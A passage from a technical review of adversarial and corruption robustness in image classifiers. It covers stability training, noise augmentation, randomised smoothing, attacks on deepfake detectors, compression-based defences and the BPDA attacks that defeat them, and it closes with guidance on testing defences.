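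This result is weaker evidence against a link between the two kinds of error, because accuracy under attack started at 13.8% and had little room to fall. Even the best network got 23% of corrupted images wrong, and Ford's argument implies that there would be nearby adversarial examples at far lower error rates than that, at least if the errors were in noise. The low starting accuracy also limits what the table can show about superposition itself, since accuracy could fall only slightly while the overlap between the directions for different classes rose about fivefold as the bottleneck narrowed. The researchers claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and they accept that there may be other causes.

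### Why noise cannot stand in for blur or fog

Ford's formula assumes noise that is equally likely to point in any direction, but blur, fog and a loss of contrast each push a photograph in a direction that depends on the picture. For example, halving the contrast of a photograph whose values have a standard deviation of 0.25 moves it by about 48 in the L2 norm, farther than the noise in the worked example. Whether this crosses a boundary depends on how far away the boundary is in that direction, which cannot be inferred from the error rate in noise.

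Measurements confirm that accuracy in noise can improve while accuracy on other corruptions gets worse. Ford and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks: one trained normally, one trained adversarially and one trained on images with added noise of up to σ = 0.1. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, averaged over five levels of corruption severity.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained on noise |
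|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| All corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training and noise training both raised overall average accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy on fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% for the adversarially trained one and 19.4% for the noise-trained one. Both methods helped greatly with glass blur but not with motion blur. Plausibly, networks trained to ignore fine random detail rely more on broad differences in brightness, which fog and low contrast weaken.

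Light JPEG compression can make random noise much more harmful to a network's accuracy, even if the network was trained on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on noisy ImageNet photographs, and it labelled 57% of images correctly under the severest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C when the software added the noise directly. On the benchmark's published files, which are lightly compressed JPEGs, its accuracy was 10%. In one example, the network labelled a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence but labelled the compressed version "submarine". A person can hardly see the difference between the two versions, which came from ordinary compression and not from a search for a change that would fool the network.

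## Defences built for ordinary image changes, tested against attacks

Engineers can make a network less sensitive to compression, blur or noise by training it on images altered in these ways. This takes much less computation than adversarial training, which has to recompute an attack at every step. In most tests, however, it gave only slight protection against attacks, or the attack was too weak to show whether the training helped. The main exception is randomised smoothing, which trains the network on noisy images, takes a vote among its predictions for noisy copies of each input, and comes with a mathematical guarantee.

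### Stability training

The 2016 Google study by Zheng and colleagues was motivated by two practical failures. In one, the neighbouring video frames, which look identical to a person, received scores of 27% and 63% for "fox". A program that accepts only labels scoring above 50% would find the fox in one frame and miss it in the other.

The other failure involved near-duplicates, such as a photograph and a compressed copy of it, which an image search engine needs to recognise as the same picture. The network turned each image into an embedding, a list of 64 numbers that should be close to the lists for similar images. The program classed two images as near-duplicates if the L2 distance between their embeddings was below a threshold. For some photographs, the distance to a JPEG copy at quality 50 was about as large as the distance between two quite different pictures, so no threshold could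 classify both pairs correctly.

Stability training adds a term to the loss that penalises such differences:

L(x, x′) = L₀(x) + α D(f(x), f(x′)).

Here *x* is a training image, x′ is a copy with Gaussian noise added to every pixel, L₀ is the loss for the original task, and D measures how far apart the network's two outputs are. The weight α sets how much the difference matters. For embeddings, D is the L2 distance. For a classifier, it is

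D = −Σⱼ P(yⱼ | x) log P(yⱼ | x′),

where P(yⱼ | x) is the probability that the network gives to class *j*.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "fox" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the noisy copy. D is then 0.55. If the noisy copy also gets 0.9, D falls to 0.33. (The paper calls D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which would be zero when the outputs agree. The printed formula is the cross-entropy, which also rewards confident predictions.)

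In stability training, the noisy copy affects only D, and the network learns the task itself from clean images. Ordinary noise augmentation would apply L₀ to the noisy copies as well, and Zheng and colleagues found that this made the network worse at the task. They tested it on 14,000 hand-labelled triplets, each with a query image, a similar image and a less similar one. The score is the number of triplets ordered correctly minus the number ordered wrongly, counting only those with an image among the top 30 search results. It fell from 7,312 without augmentation to 6,300 with noise of σ = 0.1 and 5,065 with σ = 0.2.

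The stabilised network scored 7,368 on the original images. Stabilisation raised the score from 7,286 to 7,360 under JPEG compression at quality 50, from 7,298 to 7,322 under cropping, and from 7,160 to 7,172 on small thumbnails. The paper states that all the stabilised network's scores beat the old network's score on undistorted images, but its score on thumbnails did not.

For the near-duplicate test, Zheng and colleagues paired 650,000 images from Google Image Search with distorted copies, and collected 900,000 pairs of different images from the same search. Stability training raised the share of JPEG pairs with a distance below 0.1 from 76% to 86%. At a threshold where 98% of the pairs it labelled near-duplicates were genuine, the program found 3.0% more of the JPEG pairs.

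They also tested an Inception classifier on ImageNet. The table gives its top-1 precision, the percentage of images whose highest-scoring label was correct.

| Network | Original images | JPEG quality 50 | JPEG quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 77.8 | 75.1 | 61.1 |
| Inception with stability training | 77.9 | 75.7 | 67.9 |

Heavy compression lowered the original network's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points and the stabilised network's by 10.0. At quality 50, stabilisation helped by only 0.6 points. The network improved at both settings even though the training used Gaussian noise and no JPEG images, and changed only the final layers. Training on one incidental perturbation therefore improved robustness to another, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Zheng and colleagues ran no attacks, however, so their study does not show whether the stabilised network was any harder to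 fool on purpose.

### A one-step attack on stabilised networks

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, tested stability training against FGSM, the single-step attack. They trained a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes for 30 epochs (passes through the training images), then for 10 more with either stability training or ordinary augmentation. Stability training with Gaussian noise gave higher accuracy under FGSM than no further training.

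They also used FGSM examples in place of the noisy copies. Stability training then improved accuracy at every budget tested, but ordinary augmentation with the same examples did no better than the baseline. Adversarial training, which applied the task loss to both clean and attacked images, helped little at small budgets but did best at medium ones. The paper plots these results as curves without giving exact figures.

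FGSM is an especially poor test of this method because stability training flattens the network's output close to each image. This can leave FGSM with an unhelpful gradient even if images a little farther away are still misclassified. An iterative attack such as PGD can often still find those images. Laermann and colleagues also chose their best models at a "practical" ε of 0.001, about a quarter of one 8-bit step. Saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would round the whole perturbation away. They acknowledge that success against FGSM is a limited indicator of adversarial robustness.

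Their results are better evidence about incidental changes. Augmentation with images that had been shrunk and re-enlarged lowered accuracy on JPEG images by nearly 10% compared with the baseline, but stability training with the same images did not cause this drop. Neither method's benefits for noise and compression carried over noticeably to rotations and crops.

### Random noise in training

In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors compared training on random changes with training on adversarial ones. They trained one MNIST network on digits in which each pixel randomly rose or fell by 0.25, and another on digits in which each pixel changed by a random amount of up to 0.25. Under FGSM with the same limit of 0.25 per pixel, their error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for the undefended network, so the noise made almost no difference. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error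 to 17.9%, though that figure probably overstates robustness because the test used the same attack as the training. The noise clearly failed as a defence, since FGSM is a weak attack and still defeated both networks trained with it.

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, report a similar gap on CIFAR-10. One of their networks, which compresses the signal inside every convolutional layer, withstood Gaussian noise but not gradient-based attacks.

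RobustNet adds fresh noise before every convolutional layer, both in training and in use. It resisted attacks better than the other noise and compression defences in the study, but partly because its random gradients misled the attacker. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 10 noisy runs, RobustNet's accuracy was about 10% lower than under ordinary PGD. Averaging over more runs reduced accuracy little further, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the remaining accuracy is real robustness.

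The defence works only if the network is trained with the noise. In a variant that adds noise to the network's weights, a standard deviation of 0.01 brought no robustness, and 0.02 reduced a network trained without noise to guessing. Training with the noise made a standard deviation of 0.07 usable and improved robustness, though accuracy on clean images fell.

### Why typical changes leave rare directions open

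Training noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves a 224 by 224 photograph by only 0.1 along any one direction. If an attack succeeds by moving the photograph 0.5 along the most damaging direction, that is five standard deviations, and only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million moves that far. If training uses the photograph 90 times, with fresh noise each time, the chance of including such a copy is about one in 40,000.

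Training lowers the average loss over the sampled copies, and a direction sampled this rarely adds almost nothing to that average. Goodfellow and his co-authors gave a similar explanation for their result, which was that most noisy copies are hardly more difficult than the original image.

Noise training can still have an effect beyond the sampled points. If the decision boundary is roughly flat, fewer errors on noisy images imply that the boundary is farther away, though the distance grows slowly as errors fall. More noise would help, since with σ = 0.5 a typical copy moves 0.5 along the damaging direction. But the copy also moves 194 in total, and learning to classify such noisy images reduces accuracy on clean ones.

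Training on JPEG compression and blur covers even fewer directions. One number sets the JPEG quality and another sets the width of the blur, so the altered copies of each photograph form at most a two-dimensional surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The network learns to give the same label across that surface, but an attacker can choose changes that move the image off it.

AugMix, a training method that Hendrycks and co-workers published in 2019, uses a much larger family of changes. It applies random chains of operations such as rotation and shearing to copies of an image, blends the results with the original, and penalises the network when its predictions for the different versions differ. The penalty resembles the one in stability training. But AugMix picks its changes at random and doesn't search for the most damaging one, so its good performance on corruptions is no evidence of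 adversarial robustness.

### Comparisons matched by damage

Two papers by Gulshad and her co-authors seem to contradict this account. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, they trained ResNet-152 networks on six ordinary changes, including elastic distortion, occlusion (a dark shape covering part of the picture) and Gaussian noise, and tested them on attacked images. They tuned each ordinary change and the attack to lower the original network's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

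On datasets of birds and cars, training on the ordinary changes recovered all the accuracy lost to the attack. On two other datasets, it cut the loss to 2 or 3 points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images exceeded the original network's accuracy on clean ones. Laugros and colleagues had found no such benefit in 2019, and Gulshad's team attribute the disagreement to having matched the perturbations in their own study.

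Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, extended the comparison to six datasets. Their networks train first on clean images, then on clean and altered images together. A CIFAR-10 network trained on four ordinary changes at once was 1.63 points more accurate on clean images than the original network. On attacked images, its accuracy was 1.38 points above the original network's clean accuracy. The attack therefore lowered the retrained network's accuracy by 0.25 points, compared with 10 points for the original network.

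However, the attack was extremely mild. Gulshad and Smeulders report the mean squared difference between clean and altered CIFAR-10 images as 0.02 for the attack, 11.79 for Gaussian noise and 602.61 for a wave-like distortion. The last figure is possible only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. If all three figures use that scale, the attack changed pixel values by about 0.14 of a step (the square root of 0.02), compared with the 8 steps that the common budget allows. The attack had to be this small because the perturbations were matched by the damage they do, and a larger attack would have lowered the original network's accuracy by far more than 10 points.

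It is also unclear which network the attack targeted. Neither paper states that Gulshad's team recomputed it on each retrained network, and both define an adversarial image by its effect on the original network. If they reused the same images, they measured how well the attack transfers. Mądry's results showed that transferred perturbations can be almost harmless to a network that is still vulnerable to direct attack. The loss of only a quarter of a point fits this explanation, though it doesn't prove it. The results would be strong evidence of carry-over only if they held up against PGD or AutoAttack, computed on the retrained networks at a standard budget.

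### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn robustness to random noise into a guarantee against optimised perturbations. The method runs an ordinary network, called the base classifier, on many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote among its predictions.

1. Make *n* copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
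2. Classify every copy with the base classifier.
3. Return the most common label, or abstain if its lead over the next one could be due to chance.

With an unlimited number of copies, the vote would return

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + η) = c ), with η ∼ N(0, σ²I),

which is the class *c* that the base classifier *f* is most likely to give when it sees *x* with random noise η.

Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

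R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the winner. R is called the certified radius. The proof makes no assumption about the network or about what the attacker knows, so a cleverer attack cannot overturn it.

The argument is easiest to follow with two classes. An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts all its noisy copies by δ. The winning class loses the most votes if the base classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. In that worst case, its share of the vote falls from p_A to

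Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This equals R, because p_B = 1 − p_A when there are two classes.

Suppose σ = 0.25, and the classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph "whale". The true probability of that label could be slightly below 0.99, so the method uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence, here about 0.989. It assigns all the remaining probability to a single other label, so p_B = 0.011. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, R = 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57.

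Ford and colleagues applied the same two-class formula to roughly flat boundaries. Cohen's guarantee holds for any boundary, because a flat one is the worst case, but it applies only to the vote. The base classifier alone may still make errors much closer to the image.

The radius is useful only if the base classifier can recognise very noisy pictures. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97 on a 224 by 224 photograph, and a network trained only on clean images classifies such noisy pictures poorly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained with noise augmentation, using the same σ as in the vote. They tested a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that the vote labels correctly with a certified radius no smaller than the one given.

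| L2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of unaltered images correctly, so even the smallest radius in the table costs about nine points.

These radii are also small compared with the usual L-infinity budget of eight 8-bit steps. A change of L2 length 0.5 spread evenly over the photograph moves each pixel value by only a third of a step. Cohen and colleagues prove that Gaussian smoothing cannot certify any perturbation outside the L2 ball without further information about the base classifier. Most crops and blurs lie far outside that ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes later work that certifies regions of other shapes, and negative results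 on smoothing.

Certification is slow because it needs so many copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. Even if every copy gets the same label, that number can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ. (A summary table in the paper pairs a radius of 2 with σ = 0.5, for which the limit is 1.9, so that entry seems to be a mistake.)

A prediction without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can exploit this by bringing the vote close to a tie with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius. The winner doesn't change, but the system may be unable to identify it and so abstain.

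### Detectors of AI-generated images

Programs that detect AI-generated pictures need to withstand ordinary processing, because most of the pictures they check have been resized and compressed by websites. People also try to fool them. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 as a detector on 720,000 images, half real and half from the image generator ProGAN. In their main version, each training image had a 50% chance of being blurred and a 50% chance of being JPEG-compressed at a random quality from 30 to 100.

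This augmentation made the detector more robust to processing and helped it recognise images from unfamiliar generators. Wang and colleagues scored the detector by average precision, where chance is 50% and ranking every fake above every real image scores 100%. The score rose from 67.0% to 98.1% for GauGAN and from 72.2% to 88.2% for BigGAN. It fell from 98.2% to 66.3% on a set of face-swap images, perhaps because blur and compression hide the fine detail that distinguishes them from real images.

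Carlini and Farid (2020) then attacked the detector in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a lower value means the detector usually gives the real image the higher "fake" score.

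| Change to the fake images | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression and blur | 0.97 | above 0.94 |
| Attack on the lowest-order bit of the pixels | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| One computed patch, covering about 1% of every image | 0.97 | 0.085 |
| Perturbation computed on a different detector | 0.96 | 0.22 |

Ordinary processing barely affected the AUC, while every attack pushed it well below chance. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real images, half of the fakes passed as real after a change to the lowest-order bit in 1% of their pixels. In one example, the detector rated a generated portrait of a fictional congressional candidate 87% likely to be fake, but 99% likely to be real after an invisible perturbation.

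The last row of the table is the most relevant to practice, because the attackers did not use the target's weights. They trained their own detector, a smaller network with an AUC of only 0.85, and used it to compute the perturbations. Keeping a detector's weights secret therefore offers little protection if an attacker can train a similar detector.

The attacks needed perturbations roughly ten times smaller than those that fool an ImageNet classifier. When averaged over 2,000 images, the perturbations formed a regular pattern aligned with JPEG's 8 by 8 blocks. Carlini and Farid suspected that the detector had learned from a compression artefact in its training images, but had not confirmed this. If they were right, training on randomly compressed images had not stopped the detector from relying on traces of compression.

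A high AUC also overstates how well the detector works after ordinary processing. AUC measures performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses just one. Carlini and Farid note that resizing, cropping or recompression often lowers the detection rate for fakes by more than ten percentage points.

Later researchers extended the attacks to other detectors, but *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024) points out that two of the follow-up studies did not cover more modern detection methods. *RAID* (2025) helps to fill that gap with a collection of ready-made adversarial images for testing detectors, computed by attacking several recent ones. The images also fooled detectors that were not used to compute them. Since these are transfer attacks, a detector that passes the test could still fail against an attacker who has its weights.

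## Image processing used to remove an attack

A defender can process each image before classification to try to erase any optimised perturbation. The prediction is then *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *f* is the unchanged classifier and *g* is an input transformation such as compression, resizing or smoothing. The idea is reasonable because an attack may depend on changes of a few brightness levels per pixel, while the objects in a photograph remain recognisable after much larger changes. The defender does not need to retrain the network or know anything about the attack.

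Early tests gave impressive results, but against attackers who ignored the transformation. Accuracy fell steeply once they took it into account.

### What rounding does to a perturbation

JPEG rounds each coefficient of a block to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 35 becomes 32. If an attack raises the coefficient to 39, it still becomes 32, and the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 41, it becomes 48, so rounding turns a change of 6 into one of 16.

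An attack that changes every brightness value in a block by one level shifts the block's JPEG coefficients by a root-mean-square average of 1. At quality 75, the usual rounding steps for brightness range from 5 to 61, so rounding removes most of these shifts. An attack of ten levels shifts the coefficients by an average of 10, enough to change the rounded values of many coefficients with small steps.

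Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and her co-authors found the corresponding pattern in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. They attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet network, with FGSM and then compressed the images at quality 75. They computed the attack from the network's gradients without accounting for the compression. OverFeat's accuracy on unaltered images was 58%.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy after JPEG compression (%) |
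|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23 | 48 |
| 5/255 | 11 | 26 |
| 10/255 | 9 | 17 |

JPEG compression recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy for the smallest perturbations but only 16% for the largest. Even the largest perturbations were barely visible, so Dziugaite's team concluded that JPEG alone can't protect a network.

The researchers suggested that compression works by returning the image to the kind of data the network was trained on. ImageNet's photographs are JPEGs, and an attack probably produces an image that no JPEG file would contain. To test whether any change of that size would disrupt the attack equally well, they randomly shuffled the changes that JPEG made to each attacked image and added those instead. Accuracy fell to 7%. The pattern of JPEG's changes therefore matters, but some of the fall may be ordinary damage from noise, because the researchers didn't add the shuffled changes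 to clean images.

Heavier compression removes larger perturbations, up to a point. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018) ran an iterative attack with a budget of 15 levels on 1,000 ImageNet images. The attack reduced an Inception network's accuracy to 1.6%. Light JPEG compression raised accuracy to only 3.1% and a much heavier setting raised it to 45.2%, but an even heavier one raised it to only 39.3%. They did not report accuracy on clean images, so it is unknown how much the heavier settings reduce it.

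### Stronger transformations and retrained networks

Chuan Guo and his co-authors tested five transformations in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. Besides JPEG, they tried reducing each colour value to 3 bits and averaging the predictions for 30 random crops. The other two rebuild the image:

- total variation minimisation discards about half of the pixel values at random, then finds a smooth image that fits the rest;
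- image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches taken from clean photographs.

They ran FGSM, its iterative version, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack on a ResNet-50. They measured the size of a perturbation as its L2 norm divided by the image's, and set it to about 0.06 in the main comparisons. For the iterative attack, this is a change of roughly six steps on the 0–255 scale per pixel value.

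These transformations also damage clean images, so Guo's team retrained the network on transformed images. The network retrained on quilted images labelled 70% of clean images correctly. It labelled 64% to 66% of attacked images correctly when the attack targeted the ordinary ResNet-50, but 31% to 40% when the attack targeted the retrained network itself. Having the retrained network's weights therefore made the attacks far more effective, even though the attacker still knew nothing about the transformation.

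Guo's team called these settings "black-box" and "gray-box", and reported that their best defences eliminated 90% of strong black-box attacks and 60% of strong gray-box attacks. The 90% figure measures how well attacks transfer from another network, so it is little evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who can work on the defended system.

*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) compresses each 8 by 8 block of an image at a quality picked at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. It then takes a vote among networks retrained on images compressed at those qualities. Das and colleagues tested this defence on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet without taking the defence into account.

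DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered the unprotected network's accuracy to about 10%. Plain JPEG recovered up to 98% of the accuracy lost to DeepFool, and SHIELD recovered up to 94%, so the paper's headline figure of 98% comes from plain JPEG. Against FGSM and its iterative version, with budgets of up to eight levels, SHIELD recovered more accuracy than JPEG at any single quality setting.

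The DeepFool result is weak evidence, because DeepFool leaves an image barely across the classifier's decision boundary, and almost any processing can move it back. Guo's team had enlarged such perturbations to make the test harder. Das and colleagues did not, arguing that this would conflict with the attacks' aim of finding the smallest change. But an attacker who expects compression has no reason to stop at the smallest change that fools the classifier when the image is uncompressed.

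### Attacks that include the transformation

Guo's team argued that the best transformations are random and difficult to differentiate, which leaves attackers without a useful gradient. This can produce gradient masking, in which a defence hinders gradient-based searches without moving the nearest misclassified images any farther from the original. JPEG's rounding is a simple example because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

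Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) proposed backward pass differentiable approximation, a way to replace the missing gradient. In the simplest form of the attack, each step works as follows.

1. Apply the real transformation to the current image, giving *z* = *g*(*x*).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at *z*.
3. Change *x* in the direction this gradient gives, as if the transformation had left the image unchanged.
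4. Bring the image back within the budget and repeat.

The approximation is

∇ₓ L(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) ≈ ∇_z L(*f*(*z*), *y*).

It often works because a useful transformation has to return an image similar to the one it receives. In the earlier example, the attacker keeps raising the coefficient from 35, although its rounded value doesn't change at first, and eventually reaches 41, which rounds to 48. If *g* makes random choices, the attacker also averages the gradient over several draws. In a more elaborate version, the attacker trains a smooth network to imitate the transformation and computes gradients through that network. Shin and Song had already published a differentiable approximation of JPEG in 2017.

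In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), Räber, Plesner and colleagues used JPEG compression at quality 25 to protect a ResNet-50 on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Under an iterative attack with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 98% when the attacker left the compression out of the optimisation and 21% when the attacker included it. For a vision transformer, the figures were 56% and 4%. Without any defence, the ResNet-50 scored 4% and the transformer 1%.

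Compression can therefore protect a network well against an attacker who doesn't expect it. But JPEG is among the first transformations an attacker would guess, so keeping the method secret offers little protection.

The identity approximation in step 3 is less accurate when compression is heavy. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, measured the effect on the full ImageNet task, again with JPEG at quality 25. With a budget of 4/255, an attack using the identity approximation reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 70.3% to 18.7%, and one using a smooth version of JPEG reduced it to 8.7%. Running the smooth-JPEG attack for 400 steps instead of ten reduced accuracy to 0.3%. Heavy compression therefore makes the identity approximation less efficient but doesn't make the defence safe. These experiments used plain JPEG, so they don't measure how well SHIELD's random blocks and voting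 would resist such attacks.

### The cost of discarding information

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, give a more general reason to doubt that processing can remove an attack without damaging the content. They identified the directions in image space along which a network's decision boundaries curve most, and kept only the parts of the images that lay along them. In many cases, fairly few of these directions were enough for the network to classify almost as well as before. Adversarial perturbations lay largely along the same directions.

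A transformation that removes the directions an attack uses therefore also removes information the network uses to recognise objects. An attacker can still use any remaining directions that help determine the label.

Jetley and colleagues shrank 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before AlexNet classified them. The resizing lowered accuracy on clean images from 57.8% to 48.1%. It also cut the success rate of DeepFool perturbations, computed for the network without resizing, from 100% to 41.7%. Making the perturbations ten times larger raised the rate to 88.3%, though their norm was still about 1.5% of the images' norm. When the researchers restricted DeepFool to the directions that survive resizing, it was as effective as it had been on the original network.

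AlexNet had not trained on resized images, and Guo's results suggest that retraining can recover much of the lost accuracy on clean images. But retraining does not remove the other problem, because the network must still base its decisions on something in the processed image.

### Learned compression

A learned codec is a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Researchers judge codecs by distortion, which is how much each rebuilt image differs from its original, and by realism, which is how closely the rebuilt images as a group resemble natural photographs. A realistic codec may discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and invent a plausible one. This might help a defence because the invented detail could obscure a perturbation, and the classifier would receive a natural-looking image instead of one full of compression artefacts.

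*Keep It Real* tests this idea with attackers who know about the codec. The table shows a ResNet-50's percentage accuracy on ImageNet with an attack budget of 4/255. The attacks in the last column used a trained imitation of the codec and took 100 steps, while the others took ten.

| Codec | No attack | Attack ignores codec | Gradient through codec | Gradient through imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
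| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 1.0 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 58.8 | 16.4 | 18.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 47.6 |

An attack through the defence can make a weak defence look immune, as it does with Hyperprior (fourth column). An attack that ignores Hyperprior does considerable damage, and one that uses an imitation of it nearly always succeeds. Räber and colleagues also replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, and the attack through the defence performed no worse, so the real gradient had contained almost no useful information.

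The best evidence that realism helps against attacks comes from CRDR, a codec with an adjustable realism setting. Raising the setting increased accuracy under the strongest ten-step attacks from 16.3% to 34.5%. With 400-step attacks, tested on 5,000 images, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 19.2%. Higher accuracy on clean images explains only part of this gain. As a share of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, the 400-step figures are about 17% at low realism and 31% at high realism.

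Realistic reconstruction therefore made these attacks harder, and the advantage remained after a much longer search. Part of that advantage may arise because the classifiers had not trained on compressed images and were unfamiliar with the artefacts of the low-realism setting. Retraining them might narrow the gap. At the larger budget of 8/255, accuracy with high realism fell from 24.4% after ten steps to 8.9% after 100 and 6.5% after 400.

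The researchers also checked for gradient masking by measuring how unevenly the loss varied around attacked images. The standard deviation was 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with the low-realism codec and 0.32 with the high-realism one. Both settings made the loss much rougher, but higher realism added no masking by this measure. The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that CRDR still masks gradients to some extent, so better attacks may be possible.

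The team's earlier paper reported that compressing an image repeatedly made the defence much stronger, with over 90% accuracy at 8/255 after five rounds of JPEG on the ten-class task. *Keep It Real* attributes most of this effect to gradient masking. On ImageNet, a network protected by 50 rounds of JPEG had an accuracy of 67.9% when the attack computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.1% when it computed them through only one. This makes sense because a second JPEG save with the same settings changes little, so the extra rounds barely alter the image but make useful gradients much harder to compute.

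Adding CRDR also slightly reduced the accuracy of networks that were already robust. Accuracy fell for all 11 of the leading ImageNet networks tested from RobustBench, with and without an attack. The best went from 70.7% to 66.8% under attack at 4/255. Without the codec, the 11 networks scored between 58% and 71% at that budget, far above the 35.9% of an ordinary ResNet-50 with CRDR. Most of them are larger and more modern than a ResNet-50, so the codec doesn't account for the whole difference.

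### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can rebuild an attacked image. Räber and colleagues left diffusion-based codecs out of their main study because of the computation they require, which they describe as the study's main limitation. They ran small tests on a related purification defence by Lee and Kim (2023). Lee and Kim had defeated an earlier defence of this kind, but had tested their own only with the attack that defeated the earlier one.

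The purifier took over an hour to process 100 images, while CRDR took 1.5 seconds on the same graphics card. The purifier also makes random choices, so the same input can produce visibly different outputs. An attack using a trained imitation of the purifier did not reduce accuracy, which was 69% on attacked images and 68% on clean ones. The researchers concluded that the imitation had not captured the variation in the purifier's outputs, and did not take the result as evidence of robustness.

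They then attacked a weaker version with only nine diffusion steps, which let them compute gradients through the whole process. They used 64 images that the system had classified correctly, a budget of 8/255 and 100 attack steps. Average accuracy over the second half of the run was 28%, or about 20% after allowing for the images that the system gets wrong anyway. The system classified only 14% of the images correctly at every step. With so few images, the 28% could easily be off by ten percentage points, but it shows that the failure of the less computationally demanding attack had been misleading.

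Many purification defences use randomness and a lot of computation, which makes them difficult to attack thoroughly. This weakens the evidence for them, because measured accuracy can stay high even if many damaging perturbations exist. In one test, a high-end processor could attack only about 16 images a day.

### What a convincing test would include

The transformation and the classifier have to be tested as a single system, against an attacker who has full knowledge of both.

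- **Several kinds of gradient.** The attacker should try gradients through the real transformation, the identity approximation and a trained imitation. An image should count as safe only if every attack on it fails.
- **A long enough search.** The number of steps should increase until accuracy stops falling. Ten steps nearly doubled CRDR's apparent accuracy at 4/255.
- **Larger budgets.** Accuracy should approach zero as the budget grows. Hyperprior kept 78% at 16/255 under attacks through the codec, a clear sign that the attack was failing.
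- **Simpler versions of the defence.** An attack computed through one round of compression or a different realism setting may beat one computed through the exact system.
- **Weaker attackers as a check.** If an attack that ignores the defence or uses no gradients does more damage than the full attack, the full attack is faulty. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* acknowledges that it tested only gradient-based attacks.
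- **Repeated trials for random defences.** The attacker should average gradients over many draws, and the tester should classify each final image several times.

The report should also give accuracy on clean images and results for the same network without the transformation and for an adversarially trained network of similar size. A defence that withstands its testers' best attacks could still fail against a better one, unless it has a mathematical guarantee like that of randomised smoothing.

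## Defences built for attacks, tested on ordinary image changes

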